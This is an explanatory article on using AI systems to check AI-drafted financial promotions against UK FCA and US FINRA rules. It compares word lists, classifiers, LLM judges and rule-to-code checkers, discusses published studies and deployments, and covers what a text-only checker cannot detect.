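# Using AI to check AI-written financial promotions and other regulated communications, and how the checks fail

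## The rules on financial communications and why firms turn to AI checkers

A regulated communication is a message, such as an investment advertisement, a risk disclosure or a letter to clients, whose content must satisfy a law or a regulator's rules. Financial firms have traditionally had one person write the message and another, with a specific qualification, approve it. Some firms now use an AI model, the generator, to write the draft and have added an AI system, the checker, to decide whether the draft breaks a rule. The protection the checker offers depends on which breaches it misses.

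### What the rules demand

In the United Kingdom, *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 21* (2000) prohibits anyone acting in the course of business from communicating an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity, unless they are an authorised person or an authorised person has approved the content. An authorised person is usually a firm with permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Such an invitation or inducement is usually called a financial promotion. "Investment" includes cryptoassets, and the prohibition covers messages from abroad that can have an effect in the United Kingdom.

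In the FCA's conduct of business rules, *COBS 4.2 Fair, clear and not misleading communications* requires firms to make sure their communications meet the three tests in its title, taking into account the nature of the client. Suppose a fund manager advertises "a secure 7% a year". Under guidance attached to the rule, the word "secure" is acceptable only if it can fairly describe the product and the firm presents, clearly and prominently enough, the information that makes it fair. The advertisement also has to give a balanced impression of the investment's short-term and long-term prospects alongside the yield figure. If investors can lose their capital, it has to make that clear.

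In the United States, the comparable rule for broker-dealers is *2210. Communications with the Public*, usually cited as Rule 2210, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory organisation. It classifies written messages by audience. A retail communication is one that a firm distributes or makes available to more than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days. A message to 25 or fewer in that period is correspondence, and a message only to institutional investors is an institutional communication. Investment advisers have a separate marketing rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

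The general content standards require communications in all three categories to be fair and balanced and to give the reader a sound basis for evaluating the facts. Firms may not make any false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading claim. With a few exceptions, such as a hypothetical illustration of mathematical principles, they may not predict or project performance, or imply that past performance will recur. The fund manager's 7% would probably breach these standards too, as a projection and arguably as a promise. A firm also breaches the rule if it omits a material fact and the omission, in context, makes the message misleading.

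A few provisions of Rule 2210 can be applied almost mechanically. A retail communication must prominently disclose the firm's name, and the firm may not describe a return as tax-free if the investor pays the tax later. But the rule depends mostly on words such as "balanced" and "misleading", and a reader has to consider the whole message and the people who will receive it to apply them. This is why both regulators have tied the standard to a human with relevant knowledge.

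### Approval by a qualified person

In the American system, that person is a registered principal, a supervisor at the firm with the appropriate FINRA qualification. FINRA's rule requires a principal to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with the regulator, whichever comes first. The firm must keep a record of the principal's name and the approval date. Exceptions include posts on interactive online forums and messages that neither make a recommendation nor promote a product or service. Firms can supervise these more flexibly, as they do correspondence.

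In Britain, the FCA's *COBS 4.10 Approving and confirming compliance of financial promotions* bars a firm from communicating or approving a promotion unless the individuals responsible for its compliance have appropriate competence and expertise in the investment or service concerned. A firm without that expertise must either get another firm to confirm compliance or decline to approve the promotion. A firm that approves a promotion for an unauthorised business must monitor the promotion for as long as it runs and obtain a written statement every quarter that nothing material has changed.

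Both systems suit texts that a writer finishes, a second person reads and the firm then publishes unchanged. They also suit firms that produce few enough texts for the second person to read each one properly.

### What AI drafting changes

AI can produce a draft in seconds, but human review is still slow. *How contextual AI is helping transform pre- and post-marketing compliance review workflows* reports a Saifr survey of US financial marketing and compliance leaders, in which 56% of compliance leaders said their teams need four to five days to review one piece of content, and another 39% said six to ten days. FinTech Global's *How compliance teams are losing the content race* adds from the same research that 61% of compliance executives face rising review volumes. Saifr sells AI tools for this kind of review, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The overall trend is plausible,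 because marketing departments want a separate version of each message for each channel, and generative AI makes the extra versions faster to write without reducing the time needed to read them.

Compliance departments are also small. The Investment Adviser Association's *Survey* (2026), which 411 US investment adviser firms answered, found that 45% have two to five people in their compliance programme and that roughly 60% of chief compliance officers have other responsibilities. It also found that 80% of firms had formally adopted AI tools of some kind.

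Personalisation also makes communications harder to classify. A letter sent to 1,000 retail investors is a retail communication, which a principal has to approve before use. If a generator writes a different letter for each of 1,000 clients, each letter is arguably correspondence, which needs supervision but no advance approval from a principal. The letters could equally be seen as variants of a single retail communication. In a request for comment on changes to Rule 2210, FINRA (2026) acknowledged that firms find pre-use approval hard to apply to AI-generated material, partly because the applicable standard depends on how widely a message is distributed, and that speed and volume compound the problem. It proposed letting firms decide, based on risk, which retail communications need approval before use. The content standards would not change, and firms remain responsible for their communications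 whether a person or a model generates them.

An AI checker is an obvious response. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *AI in asset management*, describes the typical task as pre-screening, in which the system reads social media content or performance claims and flags statements that may be unfair, unbalanced or unsubstantiated. Use is still patchy. A-Team Insight reports that compliance was the strongest area of AI adoption in a survey of 201 US investment management firms by the compliance consultancy ACA Group, and that the uses included reviewing marketing material. But the average firm used AI in fewer than two of the survey's 20 compliance and operations workflows, and 36% used it in none. Testing lags behind adoption. Only 37% of the firms that responded to the Investment Adviser Association had policies and procedures for testing and validating their AI tools' output.

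Drug advertising and other regulated fields face the same problem, since AI can spread inaccurate medical information as quickly as it can spread bad investment claims. *Healthcare Compliance Guide 2026* (2025), from the vendor IntelligenceBank, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration plans to monitor drug advertising with AI, and that Britain's Advertising Standards Authority already uses AI to flag possible breaches on digital and social platforms.

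### How often approved material fails

It would be unfair to judge an AI checker against a perfect human approver, and FINRA's records give some idea of how imperfect human approval is. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA's Advertising Regulation Department, whose staff review each one and reply with a letter on whether it meets the standards. A principal must approve each communication before the firm files it, so everything the department receives should already have passed a qualified human reader.

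For 2023 to 2025, FINRA found that 24% of the 4,501 communications firms filed before first use were noncompliant, as were 10% of the 172,898 they filed after first use. New members must file their widely disseminated retail communications in advance during their first year, and 69% of their 1,295 filings (889) were noncompliant.

Those 889 filings largely explain why the figure for material filed before use is so high. They are about four fifths of the noncompliant filings in that group, and without them the noncompliance rate for the remaining 3,206 falls to roughly 6%. Inexperience seems to matter much more than the timing of the filing. A firm in its first year may have a properly qualified principal and still get most of its advertisements wrong.

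These figures are a rough measure of human approval. FINRA counted any filing that was not fully compliant, so a technical fault counts the same as a misleading promise of returns. The sample contains only filings that the rules require, so it leans towards new firms and particular products, especially mutual funds and other investment companies. A few heavy filers also dominate it, with an average of 299 filings per firm and a median of eight. FINRA did not separate drafts by people from drafts by models, so the figures do not measure AI-written text. A checker that passed noncompliant AI drafts 10% of the time would not necessarily have matched the human record, since the drafts, the products and the definition of a fault could all differ.

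FINRA's *Communications with the Public* lists problems found through its oversight of firms. Some promotions on social media and in mobile app notifications made promissory claims or left out material information, and some risk disclosures were missing or not prominent enough. Some firms also reviewed electronic messages without adequate samples or targeted keyword searches.

The United Kingdom has evidence of failures but no comparable failure rate. The FCA's *Review of financial promotion approvers finds some firms need to raise standards* covered ten authorised firms that approve promotions for unauthorised businesses. Some had approved advertisements with unsubstantiated claims or had let retail investors see promotions meant for professional clients. In some cases, firms had relied on third-party templates instead of doing proper checks themselves. The FCA's *Financial promotions data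 2024* reports that firms amended or withdrew 19,766 promotions that year after the regulator intervened. Nearly half came from 46 claims management companies. This total can't show how often approval fails without the number of promotions in circulation.

A promotion can also be correctly signed off and still confuse customers. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026), a review of how firms help customers understand what they buy, found that many firms relied only on compliance checks or sales data for their promotions and never tested whether customers had understood them. An AI checker that imitates the compliance check would not test understanding either.

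### Counting a checker's errors

Evaluating a checker requires a standard to score it against and a way to count its mistakes. The standard is normally an expert label, which is a qualified person's verdict on the same draft. A violation is a draft's breach of a specific rule, as that person would judge it. A miss is a violation that the checker passes, and a false alarm is a compliant draft that it flags. The counts below are invented and describe a checker that reads 1,000 drafts, 100 of which contain one violation each.

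| | Violation (expert label) | Compliant (expert label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags the draft | 80 | 40 false alarms | 120 |
| Checker passes the draft | 20 misses | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violations that the checker catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remainder, 20%. Precision is the share of flagged drafts that are real violations, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Accuracy, the share of all drafts that the checker gets right, is a poor guide when violations are uncommon, because a system that passed all these drafts would catch no violations and still be 90% accurate.

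Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single score called F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the table, this gives an F1 of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 (some publications multiply it by 100). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a checker that flagged all 1,000 drafts would have an F1 of only 0.18, with perfect recall but 10% precision. F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, but a compliance department may not. A false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a missed violation can reach the public. A checker with 80% precision and 67% recall would also score 0.73, but it would miss 33 violations instead of 20.

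Precision also depends on how common violations are. Suppose the checker catches violations and flags compliant drafts at the same rates as before, but reads 1,000 drafts from a more careful firm, where only 20 contain a violation. It catches 16 and raises about 44 false alarms, so precision drops to around 27%. A precision figure or an F1 score from a test set in which half the examples are violations can therefore be much higher than a firm will see in daily use.

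FINRA's percentages give the share of approved communications that turned out to be noncompliant. For the imaginary checker in the table, that share is 20 out of 880, or 2.3%, although its miss rate is 20%. Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many faulty drafts the approver stopped, and FINRA's data contain only the communications that principals approved. The following examples assume, for simplicity, that principals approve every compliant draft. If half of the drafts they review contain a violation, a 10% failure rate after approval means that they miss about 11% of violations. If only 12% of the drafts contain one, the same failure rate means that they miss about four fifths.

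## How an AI compliance checker works

To check a draft against a rule, a checker needs some form of the rule, which may be a list of words, a set of labelled examples, the rule's own text or a program. The checker misses different violations depending on which form it uses.

| Kind of checker | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | The characters of the draft | The phrases that match |
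| Trained classifier or guard model | The draft and, in newer versions, a written policy | A label, often with a score |
| Judge | The draft and the text of a rule | A verdict, usually with an explanation |
| Rule turned into code or logic | Facts that a language model extracts from the draft | A verdict and the conditions that failed |

### Four kinds of checker

A word list might contain "guaranteed return" and "risk-free". Mazza and Levi (2026) point out in *SCOPE* that such lists give the same result every time and cost almost nothing to run, but can't detect wording their author didn't anticipate. A list that contains only "guaranteed" would miss the fund manager's "secure 7% a year". If the firm adds "secure", the list will also flag an invitation to log in to a secure website.

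A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise a promise of returns in wording it has not seen before. Guard models are trained classifiers. According to Mazza and Levi, a small model trained on a single, well-defined rule can match far larger ones, but its accuracy falls once a policy combines several conditions and exceptions. A classifier with fixed categories must also be retrained whenever the rules change.

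To use a general language model as a judge, a firm only needs to write a new prompt. It gives the model the draft, the rule and some instructions, and asks for a verdict. Mazza and Levi describe large models used this way as accurate on complicated policies, but expensive and inconsistent, so the same draft may pass on one run and fail on the next. They were arguing for their own rule-to-code system, so their ranking of the alternatives may be biased.

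The distinction between guard models and judges has become less clear. *LPG* (2026) describes guard models that accept a written policy when they run. Such a model does the same job as a judge, finding and applying the relevant clauses in a policy that may be long, but it is usually smaller.

In a rule-to-code system, a language model translates the rule into a program or a set of logical conditions before any checking starts. A model then answers narrow factual questions about each draft, and the program combines the answers.

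### The Capital One pipeline

*A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026), from the US bank Capital One, is the most detailed public account of a checker for financial marketing. It describes a system that checks marketing emails against 460 requirements. Testing an email against every requirement would take 460 calls to a language model, so the system first selects the requirements that may apply and then tests the email against them one at a time.

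Their example is an advertisement for a checking account (a current account in the UK) with no monthly maintenance fee for the first six months. It ends with "Terms and conditions apply" and some disclosures. They pair it with a requirement that marketing for deposit accounts clearly and conspicuously disclose any fees. If the bank waives a fee for a promotional period, the material must disclose the waiver and the date the fee takes effect. The customer must also have ready access to the full terms, including a fee schedule.

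In the retrieval stage, an embedding model converts the advertisement and each requirement into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The software ranks all 460 requirements by how similar their vectors are to the advertisement's and keeps the top 50. Unlike a requirement about mortgage rates, the fee requirement should rank high, because it and the advertisement both concern the cost of a deposit account.

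In the detection stage, a language model receives the advertisement together with one requirement. It writes out some reasoning, then answers "True" for a violation or "False" for none. To check the fee requirement correctly, the model has to infer that a six-month waiver implies a fee from the seventh month, then look for the fee and its start date. Neither appears in the main text of the advertisement, but both could be in the disclosures, which Purpura and colleagues abbreviate to an ellipsis. The verdict therefore depends on both the offer and the disclosures. The software then repeats the test for the other 49 requirements.

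Purpura and colleagues chose 50 because it was the shortest list that contained at least 80% of the relevant requirements for 80% of the drafts. On 322 test drafts, the top 50 included an average of 89% of the relevant requirements. Without extra training on the bank's own material, the same embedding model needed a list of 88.

The true recall is probably lower. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the relevant requirements from only 100 candidates per draft, which the embedding model had itself picked before its extra training. The test did not count relevant requirements outside those 100 as misses. Retrieval by similarity may also work less well for omissions, since a draft that never mentions fees has less in common with a rule about disclosing them.

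The best detector was a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Purpura and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and the training process rewards the better ones. The best results came from rewarding the correct format and the similarity between the model's reasoning and a reference explanation, with no direct reward for a correct verdict, perhaps because an explanation carries more information than one word. The test had 2,162 violations and 2,162 compliant cases, each a draft paired with one requirement. The detector reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.74.

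On a balanced test, those figures imply that the detector flagged about 41% of the compliant cases. An average draft in the retrieval test had about ten relevant requirements, roughly nine of which would reach the detector. At that rate, a fully compliant draft would trigger three or four false alarms. The 40 or so irrelevant requirements in the top 50 could trigger many more, but the detection test didn't measure this because it included only requirements that the larger Llama model had labelled relevant.

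The pipeline catches a violation only if retrieval selects the right requirement and the detector then recognises the breach. Multiplying the two recalls gives a rough figure for the whole:

0.89 × 0.74 ≈ 0.66

On this estimate, the pipeline would miss about a third of violations. The multiplication assumes that the detector does equally well on the requirements that retrieval finds and on those it misses. Combined recall could be as high as 0.74 if the same requirements are difficult for both stages, and would be 0.63 if the two stages never fail on the same requirement. The calculation also assumes that violated requirements are no harder to retrieve than other relevant ones. Purpura and colleagues tested the stages on different sets of drafts and give no combined figure.

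None of this shows what a current checker can do, because three billion parameters is very small for a language model. The 1-billion-parameter versions did no better than guessing. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the choice of model matters. It tested several models on applying the US Telemarketing Sales Rule to a set of cases. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time, and Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, was right 44.6% of the time. Applying one known rule to a case is probably easier than reviewing an email, but a large model would very likely do much better than 66.5% in Capital One's detection stage. Even a perfect detector, though, would miss 11% of violations if the retrieval stage never gave it the requirements they broke.

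### Unreadable answers and model-made violations

In the Capital One study, Purpura and colleagues counted the detector's reply as "False", meaning no violation, when the software could not parse it. Up to 5.5% of the best detector's replies could have been counted this way, because that share broke the required format. This slightly distorts the score in an experiment, but a working checker of any size that followed the same rule would approve a communication whenever it could not parse the detector's reply.

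Those failures may also be more common on difficult drafts. The detector could write at most 500 tokens (word fragments) per reply, so its reply to a complicated advertisement is more likely to be cut off before the verdict. Time-outs and refusals by the model cause the same problem. The safer default is to send the draft to a person whenever the checker doesn't return a clear verdict.

A language model wrote the violations. It rewrote a compliant email to break a chosen requirement, changing as little as possible. In a second call, the model explained why the new text broke the requirement, and in a third it checked whether the text did break it. Purpura and colleagues discarded the drafts that failed this check. To produce compliant examples, they had the model remove the violation and check the result.

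This method is cheap, and because the violating and compliant versions have the same style and length, the detector can't learn to tell them apart by irrelevant features. But the confirmation step also removes the cases that the labelling model finds hardest. If that model doesn't recognise a certain kind of violation, examples of it won't appear in the training or test data. The test also inherits the labelling model's mistakes. Where that model wrongly labelled a compliant text as a violation, the detector's correct answer was counted as an error. The recall of 0.74 is therefore best read as the detector's agreement with a larger Llama model. Purpura and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how well the synthetic data represent real marketing.

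Expert labels avoid this circularity. In *CTRAG*, Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026) tested a judge on 240 compliance questions that expert analysts had already marked pass or fail, and trialled it at a Big Four professional services firm. Their pipeline retrieves in the opposite direction from Capital One's, starting from a requirement, such as whether a company assigns roles for responding to security incidents, and searching 45 company documents for passages that answer it. It reached a recall of 85% and an F1 of 78%. The documents were company policies, contracts and reports, so the result does not carry over directly to advertisements.

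### The Erste Bank loan-policy checker

A firm with few enough rules can skip retrieval and check each document against all of them. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype that does this at Erste Bank in Austria. It checks corporate loan applications, which are internal documents that account managers write, against the bank's lending policy. The judge is Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Capital One's.

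The model first extracts rules from the policy's 90 paragraphs. It discards paragraphs that set no concrete requirement for the content of an application, such as those on who may approve a loan. It then searches sample applications for the information each rule requires and discards the rule if it finds no match. In each of five runs, the model extracted between 34 and 36 rules, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in every run. All 16 rules that an expert had marked as critical were among them. Voboril used the 36 rules that appeared in at least three runs.

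Extraction can lose a rule, as retrieval can at Capital One, but the rule then goes unchecked in every application until someone notices, rather than in just one draft. The comparison with sample applications could cause this if account managers habitually leave out something the policy requires, because the samples may not contain it either and the model could discard the rule. Bank staff can at least inspect and correct a list of 36 rules before using it.

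The model checks each application against every rule separately and returns one of five verdicts: compliant, non-compliant, policy exception, missing information or manual review required. A policy exception is a departure from the lending policy that the bank may allow but must document. The last two verdicts give the model an alternative to guessing, which Capital One's True-or-False format lacked.

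Voboril ran the checker on 11 real applications, for a total of 396 rule checks. The model returned "compliant" in 290 of them, "policy exception" in 41, "non-compliant" in 38, "missing information" in 25 and "manual review required" in 2. Most of the missing information was in other documents the system could not open.

The checker flagged 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that bank staff already knew of in these applications. In one of the two misses, the model identified the exception but returned "compliant" because the application already mentioned it. In the other, the new loan lacked covenants (conditions a borrower agrees to keep, such as a minimum financial ratio). The application listed an older loan's covenants near the end, and the model could not determine which loan they belonged to.

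The checker found 11 of the 13 known exceptions, or 85%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 98%. People had already found these exceptions, which may make them easier than average to detect. The checker also found some problems that manual review had overlooked, including missing collateral, but it tended to flag too much. Voboril examined only selected findings with an expert, so the study includes no precision or false-alarm rate.

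### Turning rules into code

The Erste Bank checker still leaves a language model to interpret each rule afresh for every application. A rule-to-code system fixes the interpretation in advance. Part of the Capital One fee requirement might look like this:

```
if fee_waived_for_a_period:
    compliant = (waiver_stated
                 and fee_start_date_stated
                 and fee_schedule_accessible)
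```

A language model answers the question behind each variable, and the program determines from the answers whether the advertisement passes. The program checks the start date even if the offer sounds reasonable. If the advertisement fails, the reviewer can see which condition it failed.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a Korean privacy case. An agency outsourced the processing of personal data in June 2020 but disclosed this only in October 2021. A language model that assessed the case directly classified the agency as compliant because it had disclosed the outsourcing. The program found the violation because it included a separate question about timing.

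In their system, GPT-5 writes the code, and a verifier scores it and suggests corrections. A small model then answers the questions for each case. On the telemarketing rule, the code raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 44.6% to 92.0%. GPT-5 reached 90.7% working directly from the rule, so the main benefit is getting similar accuracy from a cheaper model. The system did much worse on 406 real decisions under Korea's privacy law, which has many exceptions and cross-references. Its F1 score was 55.3 out of 100, still well above the other methods tested.

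Translating rules into code can introduce new errors, as *Compliance-to-Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows with rules for companies listed on the Beijing Stock Exchange. Legal and compliance experts divided 361 regulations into 1,159 units, each with a subject, a condition, a constraint and any relevant context. The researchers then built 307 programming tasks from the units that suited automation. A model had to fill in one or two missing lines of a Python program in the simple tasks and write the whole program in the difficult ones. A solution counted as correct if it passed a set of automated tests.

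The model Qwen3-8B solved about 53% of the tasks at the first attempt when given only the raw regulation. This rose to about 61% when it also received the experts' breakdown of the rule, and to 78.1% when it received expert-checked reasoning steps as well. But 70% of the tasks were simple. Of the difficult tasks, which are closest to real use, the model solved fewer than 1% from the raw regulation and about 62% with both kinds of expert help. Larger models would do better, but Li and colleagues made the problem easier by excluding rules so ambiguous that no expert opinion on them was available.

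Automated tests can show that a program runs and gives the expected answers to the test cases, but not that it means the same as the law. Kim and colleagues concede that their own verifier confirms that the code is a well-formed decision procedure, but not that it preserves the meaning of the statute. A program with a mistranslated rule would repeat the error on every draft the rule applies to, whereas an AI judge that misapplies a rule on one run may apply it correctly on the next.

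### Solvers

Some systems express the rule as logical conditions and pass them to a solver, a program that checks whether any set of values can satisfy them all. In *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026) applied this method to 87 cases in which Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission had penalised a firm.

One case concerned an insurer with too little capital. The law sorts insurers into four levels by the ratio of their own capital to their risk-based capital:

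ratio = own capital ÷ risk-based capital × 100

A ratio of at least 50 but below 150 puts an insurer in level 3, where it must submit and carry out an improvement plan and take some further measures. This insurer had a ratio of about 111 and had submitted a plan but not carried it out. The system gave the solver the law, these facts and the statement "there is no penalty". No set of values could satisfy all of them, which showed that the insurer had violated the law. The solver also identified the conditions in conflict. Hsia and colleagues then used it to find the smallest change to the facts that would make the insurer compliant, which was for the insurer to carry out the plan.

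That answer depends on an assumption about facts missing from the case. The encoded law also requires a level 3 insurer to remove certain people from their posts and obtain approval for asset transactions, but the encoded facts mention neither measure. The system leaves unmentioned facts open, so the solver could treat both measures as done.

Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' system, a condition that the evidence does not settle counts against finding a violation. This may be reasonable in a legal proceeding, where the authority has to prove its case. But in a financial promotion, the violation is often a missing statement, so a checker built on the same principle could pass an advertisement because it contains no risk warning.

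Hsia and colleagues report that the language model wrote correct constraints for 75 of 87 cases (86.2%). Their other results are weaker evidence of accuracy. The solver scored 100% at determining whether a case could be made compliant, against 33.3% for a language model alone, but the solver's own output was used as the correct answer. All the original cases had also ended in a penalty, and if the solver found no violation, the system revised the constraints until it found one. A firm checking a new advertisement can't do this because it doesn't know the right answer in advance. The test also couldn't measure false alarms because it included no compliant cases.

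Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already sells a checker of this kind. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes how the service extracts logical rules and variables from a customer's document. Language models then translate each new text into those variables, and the service tests the result against the rules. AWS recommends the service for areas with complex rules, such as mortgage approvals and insurance eligibility.

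A "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's own example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The system might accept the claim if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. AWS's launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), gives an accuracy of up to 99% at detecting correct responses, but this figure does not show how many incorrect ones get through. Although the logic is exact, the translations before and after it can introduce errors. AWS acknowledged in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

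Code and solvers suit rules with thresholds, dates, required statements and explicit exceptions. FINRA's definition of a retail communication, which uses thresholds of 25 investors and 30 days, would be easy to translate into code. For the "fair and balanced" requirement, a programmer could create a variable called `is_balanced`, but a language model would still have to set its value, so the system would be a judge with some extra code. Mazza and Levi divide the work this way in their own system, using ordinary code for counting and combining answers, and small language models for questions of meaning.

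### Checkers in use

Several financial firms have said publicly that they use AI checkers on their marketing. Prudential Financial, a US insurer, uses a platform from Norm Ai, according to an interview with two of Prudential's marketing leaders that the vendor published (Norm Ai, 2026). The platform turns laws, regulations and the insurer's own policies into executable logic, reviews a draft line by line and ties each comment to a rule. Marketers run their drafts through it before compliance staff make the final checks. One of the two leaders put its accuracy at "almost 100%", but the interview doesn't include a test set, a miss rate or a definition of accuracy.

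In Britain, the trading company IG Group uses a checker from the vendor Adclear, according to *IG Group Joins ActivTrades and Trade Nation Turning to AI* (Chmiel, 2026). IG says that 87% of its marketing material is now approved within the target time and that more of it passes at the first attempt. Other users include Lloyds Banking Group and the broker ActivTrades, which cut its daily compliance review from nine hours to one. These figures measure speed. More drafts will pass at the first attempt if the checker helps marketers fix their mistakes, but also if reviewers overlook more mistakes.

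In the United States, RegEd sells an AI reviewer that covers FINRA's rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission's marketing rule for investment advisers. Panayi reports in *Rosemount financial promotions tool built to get ahead of 'AI-generated nonsense'* that the British adviser network Rosemount built its own tool. It compares promotions with FCA rules and other guidance, and for now it only makes suggestions.

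Firms also differ in how much their compliance staff review after the software has checked a promotion. At the car insurer Marshmallow, IT Brief UK reports, Adclear's software reviews material before compliance staff give final sign-off. At the broker Trade Nation, according to Finextra, marketing teams use Adclear to approve their own promotions, and compliance staff make spot checks. If the software and the marketer both miss a violation there, the promotion goes out unless compliance staff happen to pick it for a spot check.

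## What a checker cannot tell from the text alone

A checker can confirm from the text that an advertisement contains a risk warning. It may not be able to tell whether the advertisement misleads people, because that depends on facts about the product and its audience that may not be in the draft. A checker that treats the required wording as enough may pass a misleading advertisement.

### Required wording and misleading effect

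Most British consumer credit advertisements must give a representative annual percentage rate (APR), which is the yearly cost of borrowing including interest and fees. "Representative" means that at least half of consumers receive that rate or a better one, according to Credit Connect's *FCA to review APRs as a borrowing cost* (2026). Even a word list can find "representative 9.9% APR" in a draft, but to tell whether it is true, a checker would need the rates that the lender's customers actually get.

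Business Quarter's *FCA simplifies rules for consumer credit advertising* (2026) reports that a lender no longer has to call an APR "representative" if it would apply to every credit agreement that results from the promotion. This has been the rule since November 2026, so the same "9.9% APR" may be compliant from one lender and a violation from another, depending on the rates their customers get.

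A true and correctly worded rate can still give readers the wrong idea. The law firm TLT, in *FCA consults on overhaul of consumer credit financial promotion rules*, cites research in which very few consumers could explain what APR means. Many did not realise that they might not get the representative rate.

The FCA increasingly regulates the effect of a communication rather than its wording. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to write communications their customers are likely to understand, and to test and monitor them. *CONC 3* (2026), the FCA consultation that led to the November changes, proposed removing several detailed advertising rules and relying on the Duty instead. This gives marketers more freedom but leaves a checker with fewer requirements it can test by reading the draft.

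### One text, two correct verdicts

Suppose an advertisement reads "Our fund returned 12% last year", followed by a warning that past performance is no guide to the future. Two funds could both publish this truthfully. One has gained about 12% in each of the last five years. The other returned −9%, 3%, −12% and 2% in the four years before its 12% gain, so £1,000 invested five years ago is now worth about £942. The second fund's advertisement omits a longer record that most investors would want to know about, and it arguably misleads them.

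A checker that receives only the text has no basis for treating the two advertisements differently. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) make the argument more generally in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*: if the correct verdict on a text differs between two sets of facts, a checker can get both cases right only if its input distinguishes them. A more capable model might remember the fund's record from its training data, but Kumar and colleagues consider such knowledge partial and unreliable. If one in ten advertisements with this wording hides a poor record, the checker can either pass them all and miss every violation, or flag them all and raise nine false alarms for each violation it catches.

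A rule can make part of this problem detectable from the text. If the rule requires five years of returns beside any one-year figure, a checker can tell when the other four are missing. But a fund could still leave out its worst year once that year fell outside the five-year period.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2026) on Equity for Growth (Securities) describes an omission that a human approver let through. In 2018, this small corporate finance firm approved seven information memoranda, which detail an investment's terms and risks. The memoranda promoted minibonds, a high-risk investment with high promised returns, from four companies. The firms selling the minibonds charged commissions of 15% to 27.5% of the money they raised, paid out of investors' funds. None of the seven documents disclosed this.

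One of the companies, Asset Life, spent £186,000 of the £1,546,000 it raised on commissions, or about 12%. People who had bought directly from the company bore the cost too. The minibond offered 8.75% a year for three years, so Asset Life owed £26.25 in interest on each £100 invested. To pay that and return the £100, it would have had to turn the £88 left after commissions into £126.25, a gain of 43% instead of the 26% it would have needed without commissions.

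Equity for Growth knew about the commissions when it approved the documents. A checker reading only the memoranda would have found no sign of the commissions. At most, it could have asked whether there were any, if someone had put that question on its list.

### Claims, audiences and sets of messages

A checker can recognise "cheapest" as a claim that needs evidence, but the claim depends on other firms' prices, which aren't in the draft. Suppose an investment platform charges a flat £10 a month and advertises itself as "the UK's cheapest", while its only serious rival charges 0.45% of a customer's investments per year. A customer with £100,000 would pay £120 a year at the platform and £450 at the rival. A customer with £10,000 would pay £120 and £45. The claim is true only for customers with more than about £26,700, and a price change at either firm could make it false for them too.

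Credit Connect's *FCA bans CMC's misleading adverts* (2026) reports that the claims management company Conclusive Financial told consumers they would receive £1,846 on average in motor finance compensation, without explaining how it had reached the figure. A text-only checker could have noticed the missing explanation, but it could not have checked the average.

A firm may lawfully send a promotion to professional clients but break the rules by making the same promotion available to retail investors. The words "for professional clients only" would satisfy a wording check, but a firm can print them on a web page that anyone can open. Restricting the audience also doesn't excuse a misleading text. The FCA held that Equity for Growth's memoranda had to be fair, clear and not misleading even though they were aimed at groups such as wealthy and self-certified sophisticated investors.

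Personalised messages can mislead as a group even when nothing is wrong with any single one. Suppose four of a firm's ten funds gained last year and six lost money. A generator writes to each client about one fund, with its full record and the correct warnings, but the software that chooses the fund is optimised for clicks and always picks one of the four winners. Each message would pass a check on its own, but no client hears about the six losing funds, and many will conclude that the firm's funds generally do well.

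A checker that reads one message at a time has almost no chance of noticing that the software favours winning funds. If the software chose funds at random, 40% of messages would still be about a winner, so one such message doesn't show a bias. The probability of twenty in a row would be 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. A firm has to keep and examine the whole set of messages to find the pattern. This example is invented, but the Consumer Duty requires firms to tailor their communications to the intended customers, and generators make it easy to do so for each client.

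### What the FCA found at ten approvers

Human approvers make some of these mistakes too. The FCA sampled promotions from ten firms that approve them for buy now pay later, crowdfunding and corporate finance businesses. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA review finds some financial promotion approvers need to raise standards* (2026) dates the review to 27 May 2026. The FCA found unsubstantiated claims, promotions aimed at the wrong audience and reliance on templates, but did not say how often it found each.

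A checker given only the text might have helped with the unsubstantiated claims by flagging every statement that needed support. But a claim with full evidence on file can read exactly like a claim with none, so someone would still have had to check the files.

The checker would have missed that promotions were reaching the wrong audience, because the text alone doesn't show who reads it. After the review, some websites became inaccessible to retail customers, which changed who could read the promotions but not their wording. According to the FCA, the strongest approvers applied the Consumer Duty from the start of their process, which helped them make sure promotions reached the right people.

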